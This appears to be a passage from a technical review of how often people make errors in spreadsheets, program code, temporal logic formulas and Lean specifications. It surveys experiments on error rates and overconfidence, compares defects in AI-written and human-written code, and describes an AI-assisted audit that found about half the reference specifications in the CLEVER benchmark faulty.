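This is far below the 55% in Galletta and colleagues' study, and there are at least two reasons to expect a gap. Panko suggests that whatever led someone to make an error may also keep them from seeing it later. The students had also already corrected every error they noticed while building, so the remaining errors had got past the same person at least once. However, none of the students with correct models introduced an error while checking.

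People often check their own spreadsheets by seeing whether the results look reasonable. *Spreadsheet Errors* compares this to a folk remedy that is popular but does little or nothing, and cites studies in which people were poor at spotting errors by looking at numbers. In the wall example, a bid of $998 looks as reasonable as one of $1,373 to someone who has never priced a wall.

### How likely authors think an error is

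Because "quite confident" is hard to interpret, Panko asked people for percentages instead. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* reports two experiments with business school students who had taken spreadsheet courses.

In the first, 35 students built the two-year income statement alone and another 45 built it in groups of three. Afterwards they estimated the probability that their own spreadsheet contained an error. Those who worked alone gave an average estimate of 18%, and half of them put it at 10% or less, but 86% of their spreadsheets contained errors. None of the 35 gave an estimate as high as 86%. When Panko later showed one class these results and asked who thought they were among the few who had got it right, well over half raised their hands.

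The groups of three estimated a 13% chance of error, and 27% of their spreadsheets were wrong. Their estimate was closer than that of the people working alone mainly because they made fewer errors, as they were also slightly more confident. A reader could have inferred almost nothing from people's confidence about the difference in error rates, which were 27% for the groups and 86% for the people working alone.

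The second experiment tested whether a warning helps. Each of 55 students built two spreadsheets, the wall and a harder version of the income statement. Before they started, 28 of them read in bold type that 40% of earlier students had made errors on the wall and 80% on the income statement. The other 27 received no warning. All 55 estimated their chance of making an error in each spreadsheet, once after reading the problem and once after finishing.

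| Average over the two tasks | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of an error, before building | 37% | 56% |
| Estimated chance of an error, after building | 31% | 43% |
| Spreadsheets that were wrong | 69% | 57% |
| Students who got both spreadsheets right | 7% | 25% |

The warning clearly raised the estimates that students made before they began. They estimated the risk for one spreadsheet at a time, so their estimates should be compared with the share of single spreadsheets that were wrong, in the third row of the table. By that standard, the unwarned students were very overconfident, while the warned students' average estimate before they started was almost exactly right, though they may only have partly repeated the figures they had just read. Panko concludes instead that both groups were badly overconfident, because 93% of the unwarned students and 75% of the warned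 ones got at least one spreadsheet wrong, far more than they had predicted.

The warned students became less well calibrated after building their spreadsheets. Their average estimate fell from 56% to 43%, and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant. Both groups grew more confident as they worked. Panko's explanation is that people notice and fix some of their errors as they go, and take this as a sign that they are good at catching them.

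The share of students who got both spreadsheets right rose from 7% (2 of 27) without a warning to 25% (7 of 28) with one, which Panko calls more than a tripling. The paper's table gives a p-value of 0.040 (its text has 0.40, a misprint), but this comes from a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that a warning makes things worse. A two-sided test gives about 0.075. Neither task showed a significant improvement by itself. The share of spreadsheets with errors fell from 85% to 68% for the income statement and from 52% to 46% for the wall. A warning takes so little effort that it is worth giving on this evidence, but it can't be relied on to make a specification correct, since more than half of the warned students' spreadsheets were still wrong.

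Panko also asked the students how likely they were to make an error in a single cell. Their average answer was 12.5%, well above the 2% to 6% of cells that undergraduates typically get wrong on such tasks. At 12.5% per cell, an error somewhere in the larger spreadsheet, which had 42 cells in its model solution, would have been almost certain. The students therefore overestimated the risk for each cell but underestimated it for the whole spreadsheet. A specification author asked about one clause may likewise give an answer that is hard to reconcile with their confidence in the complete document.

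These participants were all students, but Brown and Gould's experienced users give little reason to think professionals judge themselves better, and the wider research that Panko reviews finds that experts are often overconfident too. The exceptions are experts who get regular, detailed feedback. Expert bridge players, who see how each hand turns out and analyse it, judge their chances well. Blackjack dealers see just as many hands but have no need to think about the results, and they are no better calibrated at blackjack than anyone else. A verification tool can't give this kind of feedback on a specification. Someone would have to compare the clauses with what their author meant and report how many were wrong.

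## Defects in program code, before and after testing

Code may contain more than 100 defects per thousand lines when first written, and about one per thousand when a customer receives it. *Facing the Facts* (2008), which applies software measures to spreadsheets, describes defect density as a curve that rises while people create defects and falls as they find and remove them.

What counts as a defect also changes between writing and release. Programmers logging their own work count a missing semicolon. Colleagues who later review the code count whatever they notice, and after release the count often includes only the problems users report.

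### Defects made while writing

The rising part of the curve is rarely measured, but the Personal Software Process (PSP) gives a detailed record of it. PSP is a training course that Watts Humphrey developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). Programmers on the course write about ten small programs and log every defect they find, including those the compiler catches. (A compiler translates code into a form the computer can run, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language.) In a 2004 column, which appears in a collection from SEI (2009), Humphrey gives results for 810 industrial developers and more than 8,000 programs:

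| Developers | Average defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| All 810 | 120.8 |
| Best 25% | 61.9 |
| Best 10% | 28.9 |
| Best 1% | 11.2 |

Developers averaged about one defect in every eight lines. The best 1%, about eight people, logged roughly a tenth as many. If every developer counts equally in that average, those outside the top quarter must have averaged about 140 defects per thousand lines. O'Reilly's *Projecting Defects*, a chapter from one of Humphrey's textbooks, gives a typical range of about 50 to 250 per thousand lines for experienced engineers.

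Some of these defects are typing mistakes. Humphrey tracked his errors during a large data-entry job and found 1.74 per thousand keystrokes. His C++ lines average 17 keystrokes, so typing alone would give him about 30 defects per thousand lines. That is more than the best 10% of developers logged for defects of all kinds. Perhaps they type better than Humphrey or corrected many slips without recording them.

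The second possibility affects the whole table. A contributor to *Analysis of some Work Breakdown Structure projects*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, argues that the column should be headed "detected defects", because the count depends on how much effort people put into looking. A programmer who keeps careless records will look better than one who keeps thorough ones. In the same discussion, Rod (2021), a former instructor on the course, doubts how much the numbers mean, because they come from individuals writing fairly small programs and leave out any effects of scale or teamwork.

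Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, analysed PSP records from 1,345 students. He discarded 289 (2.8%) of 10,223 completed assignments because their records were inconsistent, for instance listing more defects found in a review than the student had made by that point. This check can't reveal defects that nobody logged, and the records also omit any defects still in the program when the student handed it in, so the true rate is higher than the logged one. Humphrey believes that developers who record and analyse their defects are likely to cut their rate by about half, so people who have never taken the course may make more defects than those who have.

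Paulk found that program size and the programmer's ability had a significant effect on quality, but years of programming experience did not. He measured ability by performance on the early assignments, because years of experience are a poor measure of it. This fits the spreadsheet experiments, in which long experience did not guarantee correct work. The large gap between the best developers and the average also suggests that some people make far fewer errors than others, even after allowing for careless logging.

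An extract from a later book by Humphrey, published in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, counts design and coding defects separately. On 3,240 of the programs, the same 810 developers made 9,302 defects in 4,624 hours of detailed design and 19,296 in 4,160 hours of coding, so about a third of the defects were in the design. From the rates of 2.0 defects per hour in design and 4.6 in coding, Humphrey concludes that people make fewer than half as many design mistakes if they design before they code. But the rates don't establish this, because the coding rate includes typing errors and other slips that have no counterpart in a design.

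Writing a specification is probably more like designing a program than coding it. PSP data can't show how often programmers misunderstand what somebody wants, because the assignments are fairly simple and, as Paulk points out, the course has no separate stage for working out requirements. If a student misread an assignment, the resulting defect went into the log under design, coding or testing.

### Defects that inspectors find

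The programmer now compiles the thousand lines and fixes whatever the compiler rejects. By Humphrey's rule of thumb, this finds about half of the defects, so if there were 100 to begin with, about 50 are left.

Many companies then have colleagues inspect the code by reading it. Humphrey recommends reading about 100 lines an hour and no more than 200, so a thousand lines takes each reader five to ten hours. The programmer may also have read the code before compiling it. According to *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020), PSP aimed to show that personal reviews can find at least 60% of the defects that would otherwise reach compilation or testing.

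Panko tabulates four large collections of inspection results, from Weller (1993), O'Neill (1994), Cohen (2006), and Graden and Horsley (1986). They count only the defects that inspectors found. According to Panko, a group of inspectors finds 70% to 80% of defects, and the last column below uses this range to estimate the defect density before inspection.

| Collection | Errors found per line | Found per 1,000 lines | Estimated before inspection |
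|---|---|---|---|
| Weller: more than 6,000 inspections in industry | 1.9% | 19 | 24 to 27 |
| O'Neill: National Software Quality Experiment | 2.0% | 20 | 25 to 29 |
| Cohen: 2,500 inspections at Cisco Systems | 3.2% | 32 | 40 to 46 |
| Graden and Horsley: 2.5 million lines at AT&T, over eight releases | 3.7% | 37 | 46 to 53 |

The upper estimates are close to the 50 that Humphrey expects after compilation. The match may be partly luck, because Panko's table doesn't record whether the code had already been compiled or how many people read it, and a lone reader would find a smaller share of the defects than a group.

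PSP's rate of 12% per line is much higher than the 2% to 5% Panko gives for writing a line of code, partly because the lower rate, like most spreadsheet rates, leaves out errors that people and their tools had already caught. An author whose tool catches fewer slips than a compiler might therefore leave errors in more than 5% of their lines.

### Defects left at release

Programmers next test each piece of the program separately, in unit testing, and then test the pieces together, in system testing. Humphrey's rule of thumb is that unit testing finds half of the defects the compiler missed, which leaves 25 of the original 100. In a column in the SEI collection, he gives a somewhat lower figure of 10 to 20 defects per thousand lines for most large programs entering system testing.

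For finished products, Humphrey uses data that the software consultant Capers Jones published in 2000. The data are grouped by level in the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level rating of how systematically an organization develops software. Organizations at level 1 delivered an average of 7.5 defects per thousand lines, and those at level 5 delivered 1.05. Humphrey describes the defects in a level-5 product as "undiscovered". Undiscovered defects can't be counted directly, so such a figure must involve some estimation.

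Counts of defects that users report are much lower. eWeek describes a survey of 104 projects that *IEEE Software* published in late 2003. The median project had 0.15 reported defects per thousand lines in its first 12 months of use, and the median for the 27 Japanese projects was 0.02. These numbers also depend on how researchers handle missing answers. The survey team had previously released a rate a fifth as high, before it replaced blank entries with actual numbers or dropped those projects.

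Jones's level-1 figure is 50 times the survey's median. The surveyed projects may have been better than average, but probably not 50 times better. Users only exercise part of a program, they don't report everything that goes wrong, and some defects may take more than a year to show up. *Facing the Facts* points out that one defect can cause many failures while another never causes any, depending on how people use the program. The slides *Defects Density*, by yegor256, quote a similar warning from the software researcher Norman Fenton against treating fault density as a failure rate.

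The number of defects found also depends on what the reviewer is looking for. Humphrey describes a program that had supported a website for more than two years. A security audit found 16 security defects and one ordinary functional defect in it, and a reviewer who checked only whether the website worked would have counted only the functional one.

A static analyser is a program that reads code without running it and flags suspicious patterns. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) ran the analyser CodeQL on code from real software projects and reported 13.56 alerts per thousand lines of human-written code. This is nearly twice Jones's figure for level-1 organizations, but an alert may point to harmless code or a matter of style, much as the auditing software in the study of 50 workbooks mostly flagged cells with nothing wrong in them.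 An analyser can also miss a defect that doesn't match any of its patterns, so the number of alerts is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of defects.

### How much was removed, and by what

If a programmer makes 100 defects per thousand lines and one remains at delivery, then 99 of the 100 are gone, or 99%. The same calculation for each stage, starting from 100, gives:

| Stage | Defects left per 1,000 lines | Removed since writing |
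|---|---|---|
| Just written | 100 | 0% |
| After compiling | 50 | 50% |
| After unit testing | 25 | 75% |
| Delivered, level-1 organization | 7.5 | 92.5% |
| Delivered, level-5 organization | 1.05 | 99% |

The top of the table is Humphrey's rule of thumb, based largely on classroom exercises, and the bottom comes from commercial products, so no single program went through all of these rows. The figures also don't fit together perfectly. System testing would have to find 70% of the defects to reduce them from 25 to 7.5, but Humphrey says that testing a very large system typically finds less than half. His other starting figure, 10 to 20 defects, fits better, since finding half of them would leave 5 to 10.

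Still, the share of defects removed at level 5 hardly depends on the starting density. With Humphrey's range of 50 to 250 defects made per thousand lines, a final density of 1.05 means that 98% to 99.6% were removed. For level 1 the range is wider, 85% to 97%. The 0.15 from the user survey doesn't belong in the table, because using it would count every unreported defect as fixed.

Removal rates also depend on when counting starts. A team that finds 20 defects per thousand lines at inspection and delivers code with one per thousand might say that it removed 95%. If the programmers originally made 100 errors per thousand lines, the removal rate for the same code is 99%, because it includes errors caught before inspection, mostly by the compiler.

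Repairs can also add defects. Humphrey defines a stage's yield as the share of defects found, out of those present at the start plus any added during the stage. In his example, a program starts unit testing with 19 defects, the programmer adds one during testing, and the tests find seven. The yield is 7 out of 20, or 35%. In an example from *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (2021), 7% of repairs introduce a new defect. At that rate, getting from 100 defects down to one takes about 106 repairs instead of 99.

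Apart from people reading the code, programmers get four types of feedback that help them remove defects:

- The compiler rejects code that breaks the language's rules. It does this within seconds and finds about half of all defects, but it accepts a wrong line that happens to be legal.
- Running the program exposes crashes and obviously absurd results, even if nobody has written down what the right result would be.
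- Tests compare the program's behaviour with an expected result. Humphrey estimates that programmers find two or three defects an hour in unit testing, while each defect in system testing takes 10 to 20 hours.
- Users run the program in ways the developers didn't think of, and they notice when it doesn't do what they need.

The same thousand lines can get all four, which is more than many specifications can expect.

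Tests can reveal defects only under the conditions they cover. One of Humphrey's own programs had 996 lines and 104 branches, which are points where the program can go one way or another. To show how quickly the possible paths multiply, he compares a program to a square maze that allows only forward moves. With 100 branches, the maze has 184,756 routes. Many paths in a real program behave alike, but the comparison shows why a thousand-line program can pass many tests and still contain a defect.

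Humphrey argues for finding defects earlier by reading. He reports that teams trained in his methods typically find close to 99% of their defects before system testing starts, if they review and inspect their work properly. This figure comes from the method's inventor and counts only the defects that somebody eventually found. Prechelt, Unger and Gramberg (1997) noted that hardly anyone other than Humphrey had published experience with his Personal Software Process (PSP). They also found measurable benefits in their own course at the University of Karlsruhe, although they had trouble keeping students motivated.

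Humphrey's advice on how long to review is less convincing. His developers made 2.0 defects per hour of design and found 3.3 per hour of design review, so he concludes that an hour of design needs at least 36 minutes of review. This assumes that the last defect is as quick to find as the first. If defects get harder to find as the easy ones are removed, 36 minutes won't be enough to find them all.

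### Defects in code written by AI

Language models now write much of the code that people used to write, and researchers have started to compare model-written code with human-written code. The three comparisons described here examine finished code, and their results are mixed. They don't measure how many defects a model makes while writing, so none of them can be compared with PSP's figure of 120.8.

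*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* reports that CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI-written code in real projects, compared with 13.56 for matched human-written code. The AI-written code also contained fewer passwords and other sensitive values. The rate of high-risk alerts differed little between the two, and was about 0.5 per thousand lines for AI-written code. AI-written code had more alerts than human-written code in C, about the same number in C# and JavaScript, and fewer in the other languages.

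Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, reached a less favourable result. They compared human-written code with the output of ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder, using more than 500,000 samples in Python and Java, and found more high-risk security vulnerabilities in the AI-written code. One possible reason for the disagreement is that someone has usually read or run the code in a real project, while a sample straight from a model may not have been checked. The models also differ between studies, and those that Cotroneo and colleagues tested are no longer current.

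*What is the Difference Between Me and You* (2026), the most recent comparison, covers almost 800,000 pairs of functions in Python, Java and C. Each pair has a human-written function and a version that a model wrote from the same short description and list of inputs. The AI versions were roughly half as long and had about half as many branches. AI-written code had many repetitive defects such as unused inputs, while the defects in human-written code were typical of software that people have extended and modified over the years. DeepSeek-Coder differed most from the human pattern and OpenAI's models least.

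The difference in length between human-written and AI-written code makes their defect densities hard to compare. Suppose a person writes a function in 20 lines and a model writes it in 10, and each version has one defect. The human-written code has 50 defects per thousand lines and the AI-written code has 100, although both versions are equally likely to be wrong. If the longer version had two defects, the densities would be equal, but the human-written function would have twice as many defects.

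Some of the problems in the human-written code may also come from its history rather than its authors' skill. A model that writes a function from scratch hasn't had to maintain it through years of other people's changes, so the pairs don't show how a person and a model would do on the same task under the same conditions.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You* recommends that reviewers of AI-written code look for missing input validation, leftover debugging code and insecure default settings rather than excessive complexity. Automated tools can help find several of these problems, but they are much less useful for finding a function that is tidy and secure but does the wrong thing.

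## Error rates in temporal logic formulas

Writing an LTL formula is much closer to a specification author's task than writing a spreadsheet or a program is, and a few research groups have measured how often people get it wrong. In their surveys, people wrote between 21% and 66% of formulas incorrectly, depending on the group. These rates are roughly ten times the 2% to 5% that Panko gives for lines of code. However, the researchers chose questions to expose misunderstandings, so the rates can't be used directly as a forecast.

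### Three tasks in four rounds

Greenman and colleagues started their study after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake, which neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of LTL noticed. The team then set people three tasks:

- Writing: turn an English sentence into a formula.
- Reading: explain a formula in English.
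- Matching: decide whether a given trace (a sequence of states) satisfies a formula.

The study had four rounds over two years. The students came from three successive runs of an applied logic course at a private US university. Of the 29 researchers, 22 worked at least partly in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems.

| Round | Participants | Questions per person | Wrong when writing | Wrong when reading |
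|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (spring 2020) | 90 students | up to 20 | not reported | not reported |
| 2 (spring 2021) | 57 students | 19 | 47% | 23% |
| 3 (summer 2021) | 29 researchers | 9 | 28% | 15% |
| 4 (spring 2022) | 11 students | 19 | 47% | 24% |

Round 1 was a search for good questions. The questions in rounds 2 and 3 were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Those in round 4 were about a locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight, and the students explained their reasoning aloud. A formula counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the expected one.

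In every group, people were about twice as likely to write a wrong formula as to misread one. Matching was easier still, and the team found signs of a misunderstanding in about 12% of answers in Round 2, 3% in Round 3 and 14% in Round 4.

Some of the wrong formulas were correct for a different reading of the original sentence. One sentence said that the blue light "will turn on". The team meant that it would be on now or later, but some students took it to mean a switch from off to on. In Round 2, 18 of the roughly 134 wrong formulas were of this kind, and not counting them as errors lowers the error rate from 47% to 41%. The lower figure is fairer for authors who write down their own requirements, since they won't misread them, but authors who work from somebody else's document can make the same mistake as the students.

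### The missing `always`

A mishandled `always` appeared in 64 of the roughly 176 wrong formulas in Rounds 2 to 4. In each round, every writing question drew at least one answer in which an `always` was missing, either at the front or further inside the formula. One question asked for a formula requiring that each time red is lit, blue is lit at that moment or later. A correct answer is:

`always (Red implies eventually Blue)`

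Without its first word, it becomes:

`Red implies eventually Blue`

The table shows both formulas on a short trace. Its last column gives the value of `Red implies eventually Blue` from each state onwards.

| State | Red | Blue | `Red implies eventually Blue` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | off | true, because blue comes on in state 2 |
| 2 | off | on | true, because red is off |
| 3 | on | off | false, because blue never comes on again |
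| 4 and all later states | off | off | true, because red is off |

The faulty formula depends only on the first row, so it accepts the trace. The correct formula requires "true" in every row and rejects the trace because of state 3. In the earlier robot and door example, the faulty formula accepted a bad run because the door was closed at the start. But here red is on at the start and blue follows, so an author who tried the formula on the first few states would see it work as intended.

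The researchers made subtler mistakes too. Another question asked for a formula stating that the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. Four of the researchers' answers had the same flaw as this one:

`eventually (Red and next (always not Red))`

This formula requires a state in which red is on and after which it stays off forever. But red can flash on and off many times beforehand, because `eventually` can pick out the last flash. The formula needs something that keeps red off until that state:

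`(not Red) until (Red and next (always not Red))`

Twelve students in Round 2 and three in Round 4 also assumed that `eventually` refers to the first red state. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

People also had trouble with `until`. They misapplied it so often when writing formulas that Greenman and colleagues doubted whether people could use it properly. When reading formulas, about half the students in Round 2 and 9 of the 11 in Round 4 missed that `x until y` requires y to happen. Other participants believed that x has to stop when y starts, which LTL does not require. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), a talk on turning these findings into teaching tools, presents the two readings together.

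An operator's name can also cause errors. In Round 2, students used a version of LTL in which `after` meant `next`. Some wrote `Red after (not Red)`, as one might in English. The tool silently read the space before `after` as "and", so it accepted the formula but gave it a different meaning. The course later renamed the operator `next_state`, which seemed to help, and the language's maintainers agreed to make such formulas a syntax error. Students in Round 4, who used the new name, still got 47% of formulas wrong.

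### Why these are not base rates

The rates can't predict errors in ordinary work because of how the team chose its questions. In Round 1, students wrote questions for each other in a program called Quizius, which balances trying new questions against repeating those that have already produced disagreement. The typical question received six answers, and the top-ranked ones received 30 or more. For the later rounds, the team kept the questions that had revealed the most misunderstandings. The rates therefore show how often people fail on five tricky sentences, and nobody knows what share of real requirements are as tricky.

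The overall error rate depends on how many requirements are as hard as these five sentences. Suppose an author gets 28% of the hard ones wrong and makes no errors on the rest. If one requirement in ten is hard, the overall error rate is 2.8% per formula, which is within Panko's range for lines of code, but it rises to 28% if every requirement is hard.

The instructions in Round 2 also encouraged students to check that their formulas were legal LTL, but not that they were correct. Some may have used their usual tools anyway. A tool that shows example traces might have exposed many of the missing `always` operators. It would not have caught every error, because, as Greenman and colleagues note, no counterexample appears when the system and the formula are wrong in the same way. The participants also had little at stake. The students in Rounds 1 and 2 received full credit for any honest attempt,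 and the researchers who took part were unpaid.

The error rate for researchers, which is the most relevant to a professional author, comes from only 58 formulas, of which about 16 were wrong. Even if all 58 answers were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 18% to 40%. The real uncertainty is larger because each person gave two answers and the formulas covered only five sentences.

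Other features of the survey made the task easier than real work. Participants received a finished English sentence, while people writing specifications often have to work out the requirement themselves. The formulas were short and involved three lights or three parts of a locomotive. Greenman and colleagues suspect that there are many other problems in more complicated formulas. The rates are also per formula, and even these short formulas contain several operators, so a rate per operator would be lower.

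### Later surveys

The same group ran five more surveys between 2022 and 2024 with colleagues in Britain and Italy. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested beginners on ordinary LTL, and more knowledgeable people on both LTL and a variant for runs that end, such as those of a terminating program.

| Group | People | Wrong when writing | Wrong when reading |
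|---|---|---|---|
| UK students, 2023 | 22 | 21% | 16% |
| UK students, 2024 | 18 | 25% | 16% |
| Attendees of a research symposium on the finite variant, and possibly their colleagues | 24 | 34% | 20% |
| US students before any lecture on LTL | 31 | 66% | 48% |
| The same US course after a lecture | 24 | 63% | 39% |

Writing was again the harder task in every group. The rows are otherwise hard to compare because the groups answered different sets of questions, so the table doesn't show that experts are worse than students. The symposium attendees also had just 15 minutes, and only ten of the 24 finished in that time. Some mistakes count twice, because people who misunderstood a sentence in LTL usually made the same mistake in the finite variant. For example, just 14 people wrote the 24 wrong formulas of the kind described above for the "exactly one state" question.

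The US students who had attended a lecture answered almost the same questions as the students in Round 2 of the earlier study. They got 63% of the formulas wrong, compared with 47% for the Round 2 students and 28% for the researchers. The UK class of 2023 did far better. Greenman and colleagues report that 92% of its answers were correct across all three tasks, compared with roughly three quarters in Round 2. They don't give a separate figure for writing, but at most about 30% of the class's formulas were wrong, even if every wrong answer was to one of the 5 questions, out of 19, that involved writing. The class answered the questions as homework after a single lecture, and it isn't clear why it did so well. So the error rate on the same few sentences may vary by a factor of two or more between groups with some training.

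The new surveys also found errors that make a formula too strict. Asked to say that the red light cannot stay on for three states in a row, 11 of the US students' answers took this form:

`always not (next next next Red)`

They expected a string of `next` operators to cover every state up to the last, but the string refers only to the last one. The formula therefore bans the red light from the fourth state onwards. A robot constrained by this formula would be safe in this respect but unable to do anything that required the light.

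### Judging a finished specification

A specification usually has readers, who may catch errors its author missed. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can tell if a specification guarantees what they want. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can express measured quantities and time limits. The 62 participants included volunteers from the general public and people recruited through formal methods research groups.

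Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. A case showed the starting positions and a specification for the blue team's moves. The participant had to choose one of three answers:

- Every plan that meets the specification wins the game for blue.
- Some plan that meets the specification lets blue lose.
- No plan can meet the specification.

On average, participants answered 45% of cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would score 33%. But half the specifications in the pool were valid, meaning they guaranteed a win, so someone who called every specification valid would score about 50%.

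People leaned towards answering "valid". Most of their answers were correct for valid specifications but wrong for those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to consider every plan. They found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the matching answers from the LTL study, where people found it harder to recognize that a trace violated a formula than that it satisfied one. This bias is a problem for reviewers, who need to find the specifications that allow a failure.

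Familiarity with formal methods helped a little. The correlation between familiarity and score was 0.28, so familiarity accounted for only about 8% of the variation in people's ranking. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Like the spreadsheet builders in Panko's experiments, they could not tell which of their own answers to doubt. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

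The format of a specification, whether formula, decision tree or indented English text, made no significant difference to participants' scores, although many of them preferred the text. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't fully explain the low scores. The length and depth of the specifications had no significant effect either, but all the specifications were short compared with those for real robots.

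Researchers who write about temporal logic often describe it as easy for people to interpret. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, and none had tested it on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested whether working through examples would improve people's judgement. One group steered an agent around a grid to produce runs that met the specification, and looked for one that broke the rules of the game. A second group also received feedback on whether their runs met the specification, and a third did neither. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between the groups. This was higher than in the earlier experiment, but it doesn't show progress, because the game was different and the question had only two answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

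Studies of an older specification language, Z, also found that training has limits. According to Siu and colleagues, Vinter and colleagues tested computer scientists trained in Z in the 1990s and found that they often fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a specification mentioned real-world things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. In a 2014 study, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer reported higher scores from students in a specification course, who correctly interpreted 89% of symbols, 79% of logical implications and 63% of incomplete operations. Of these tasks, interpreting symbols is the least like judging a whole specification.

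### Formulas that pass for the wrong reason

Hardware engineers have another measure of faulty specifications, based on work with real designs. They use a model checker, a program that tests whether every possible run of a design satisfies a formula. Sometimes a formula passes for a trivial reason, which engineers call a vacuous pass. Suppose an engineer checks `always (open implies still)` on a model of the robot and its building, but forgot to let the door open in the model. The formula passes however the robot behaves, because "open" is never true.

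A tool can detect the problem by replacing part of the formula and checking again. If it replaces "still" with "false", the formula becomes `always (open implies false)`, which means the door never opens. If this version passes too, the robot's movements did not affect the original result, and the tool warns the engineer.

*Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 1997) reported from experience at IBM that about 20% of formulas typically pass vacuously when engineers first check a new hardware design. It also reported that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's surroundings. Purandare and Somenzi later wrote, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, only that such passes "often" signal a problem. The later *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, noted that according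 to published studies, engineers do not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. Shoham Ben-David worked on both this paper and the 1997 one.

The 20% figure has an advantage over the survey results because it comes from engineers who were checking formulas for their own purposes with a working tool. But it summarizes their experience and was not measured in a controlled count. It also isn't the share of formulas that are wrong, since some vacuous passes are harmless and others come from a mistake in the model rather than the formula.

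Many wrong formulas also pass without being vacuous. If the door is closed at the start of every run, a vacuity check will flag the faulty `open implies still`, because `open implies false` also passes. It will not flag `Red implies eventually Blue` in a design that can produce the trace in the table above. Red is on in the first state of that trace, so `Red implies false` fails, and the check treats `eventually Blue` as relevant to the result.

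## Errors in specifications and theorem statements written in Lean

The Lean statements discussed here are finished work, published for others to rely on, unlike the answers in the LTL surveys. Researchers have re-examined three large collections of these statements and found that about half of the specifications in one were faulty.

### The CLEVER audit

CLEVER is a set of 161 small programming problems, adapted from HumanEval, a well-known set of Python exercises. Each entry has an English description of a function and a Lean specification written by a person, called the reference. CLEVER's authors designed it to test AI systems, which have to do four things:

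1. Write their own Lean specification from the English description.
2. Prove that it is equivalent to the reference.
3. Write the program.
4. Prove that the program satisfies the reference.

Two specifications are equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both, so the second step is a way of grading the first. But if the two aren't equivalent, the mistake may be in the reference specification.

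*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* used this to audit the references with three AI agents (language models that can use tools and work through many steps), based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. An agent that couldn't prove equivalence had to report that it had failed, that both specifications were defensible readings of the English, or that at least one of them contradicted the English or the test cases. It had to support either of the last two answers with an argument or a counterexample.

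The auditors merged the verdicts from three runs of Claude, the strongest of the agents, and checked them by hand:

| Verdict on the entry | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reference arguably wrong | 80 |
| Reference relies on a faulty helper function | 1 |
| Reference defensible, but the agent read the English differently | 13 |
| Reference proved equivalent to the agent's specification | 65 |
| No valid specification from the agent to compare | 2 |

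They then sent the findings to the CLEVER team, who reviewed and accepted every one. This is the best evidence for the figure of 80, because the team had published the references and had reason to object. The other two agents' verdicts did not count towards the table, but they largely agreed with the findings. Between them, the two agents flagged 77 of the 81 faulty entries and only 8 of the other 80.

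The error rate is therefore about 50% per specification, and lower per clause, because most of these specifications have several clauses. The 50% figure could be slightly too low, because a proof of equivalence doesn't rule out an error that both specifications share. On entry 95, GPT-5.4 repeated the mistake in the reference, and the equivalence proof still succeeded. Two specifications that no program can satisfy are also equivalent, and Claude proved the equivalence of two such pairs. The auditors noticed these cases, but there could be others.

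### Three faulty references

The formulas below are simplified versions of faults that the audit describes, with Lean's symbols replaced by words.

Entry 12 asks for the longest string in a list, or "none" if the list is empty. The reference joins two requirements with "or" when it needs "and":

`(result is none iff list is empty) or (if result is a string, it is the longest in list)`

Suppose the list contains "a" and "abcd", and a program returns "a". The result isn't "none" and the list isn't empty, so both sides of the "iff" are false and the first requirement holds. Because "or" joins the requirements, meeting one is enough, and the wrong answer passes. A string that isn't in the list would also pass.

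In entry 23, the program has to compute the length of a string. The idea is that an empty string has length 0, and that removing the first character reduces the length by one:

`result = 0 iff string is empty and (if result > 0, then result - 1 = length of the rest)`

Here "length of the rest" is the program's own answer for the string without its first character. The author meant the "iff" to cover only the first requirement:

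`(result = 0 iff string is empty) and (...)`

But "and" binds more tightly than "iff" in Lean, just as multiplication binds more tightly than addition in arithmetic, so Lean reads it as:

`result = 0 iff (string is empty and (...))`

Suppose a program returns 7 for the string "cat". The left side of the "iff" is false because 7 is not 0, and the right side is false because "cat" is not empty. The "iff" therefore holds and 7 passes, as would any other nonzero answer for a non-empty string.

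These two references are too weak, but entry 49 is too strong. It asks for a power of two modulo p, and the reference says:

`p > 0 and result = 2^n mod p`

The first part should have been a condition ("if p > 0, then ..."). As written, it requires p to be positive, which a program can't ensure because p is an input. When p is 0, no result satisfies the specification, so nobody can prove any program correct for all inputs. The audit found this error in 15 references, more than any other error caused by Lean's notation. Another 12 had precedence errors like the one in entry 23.

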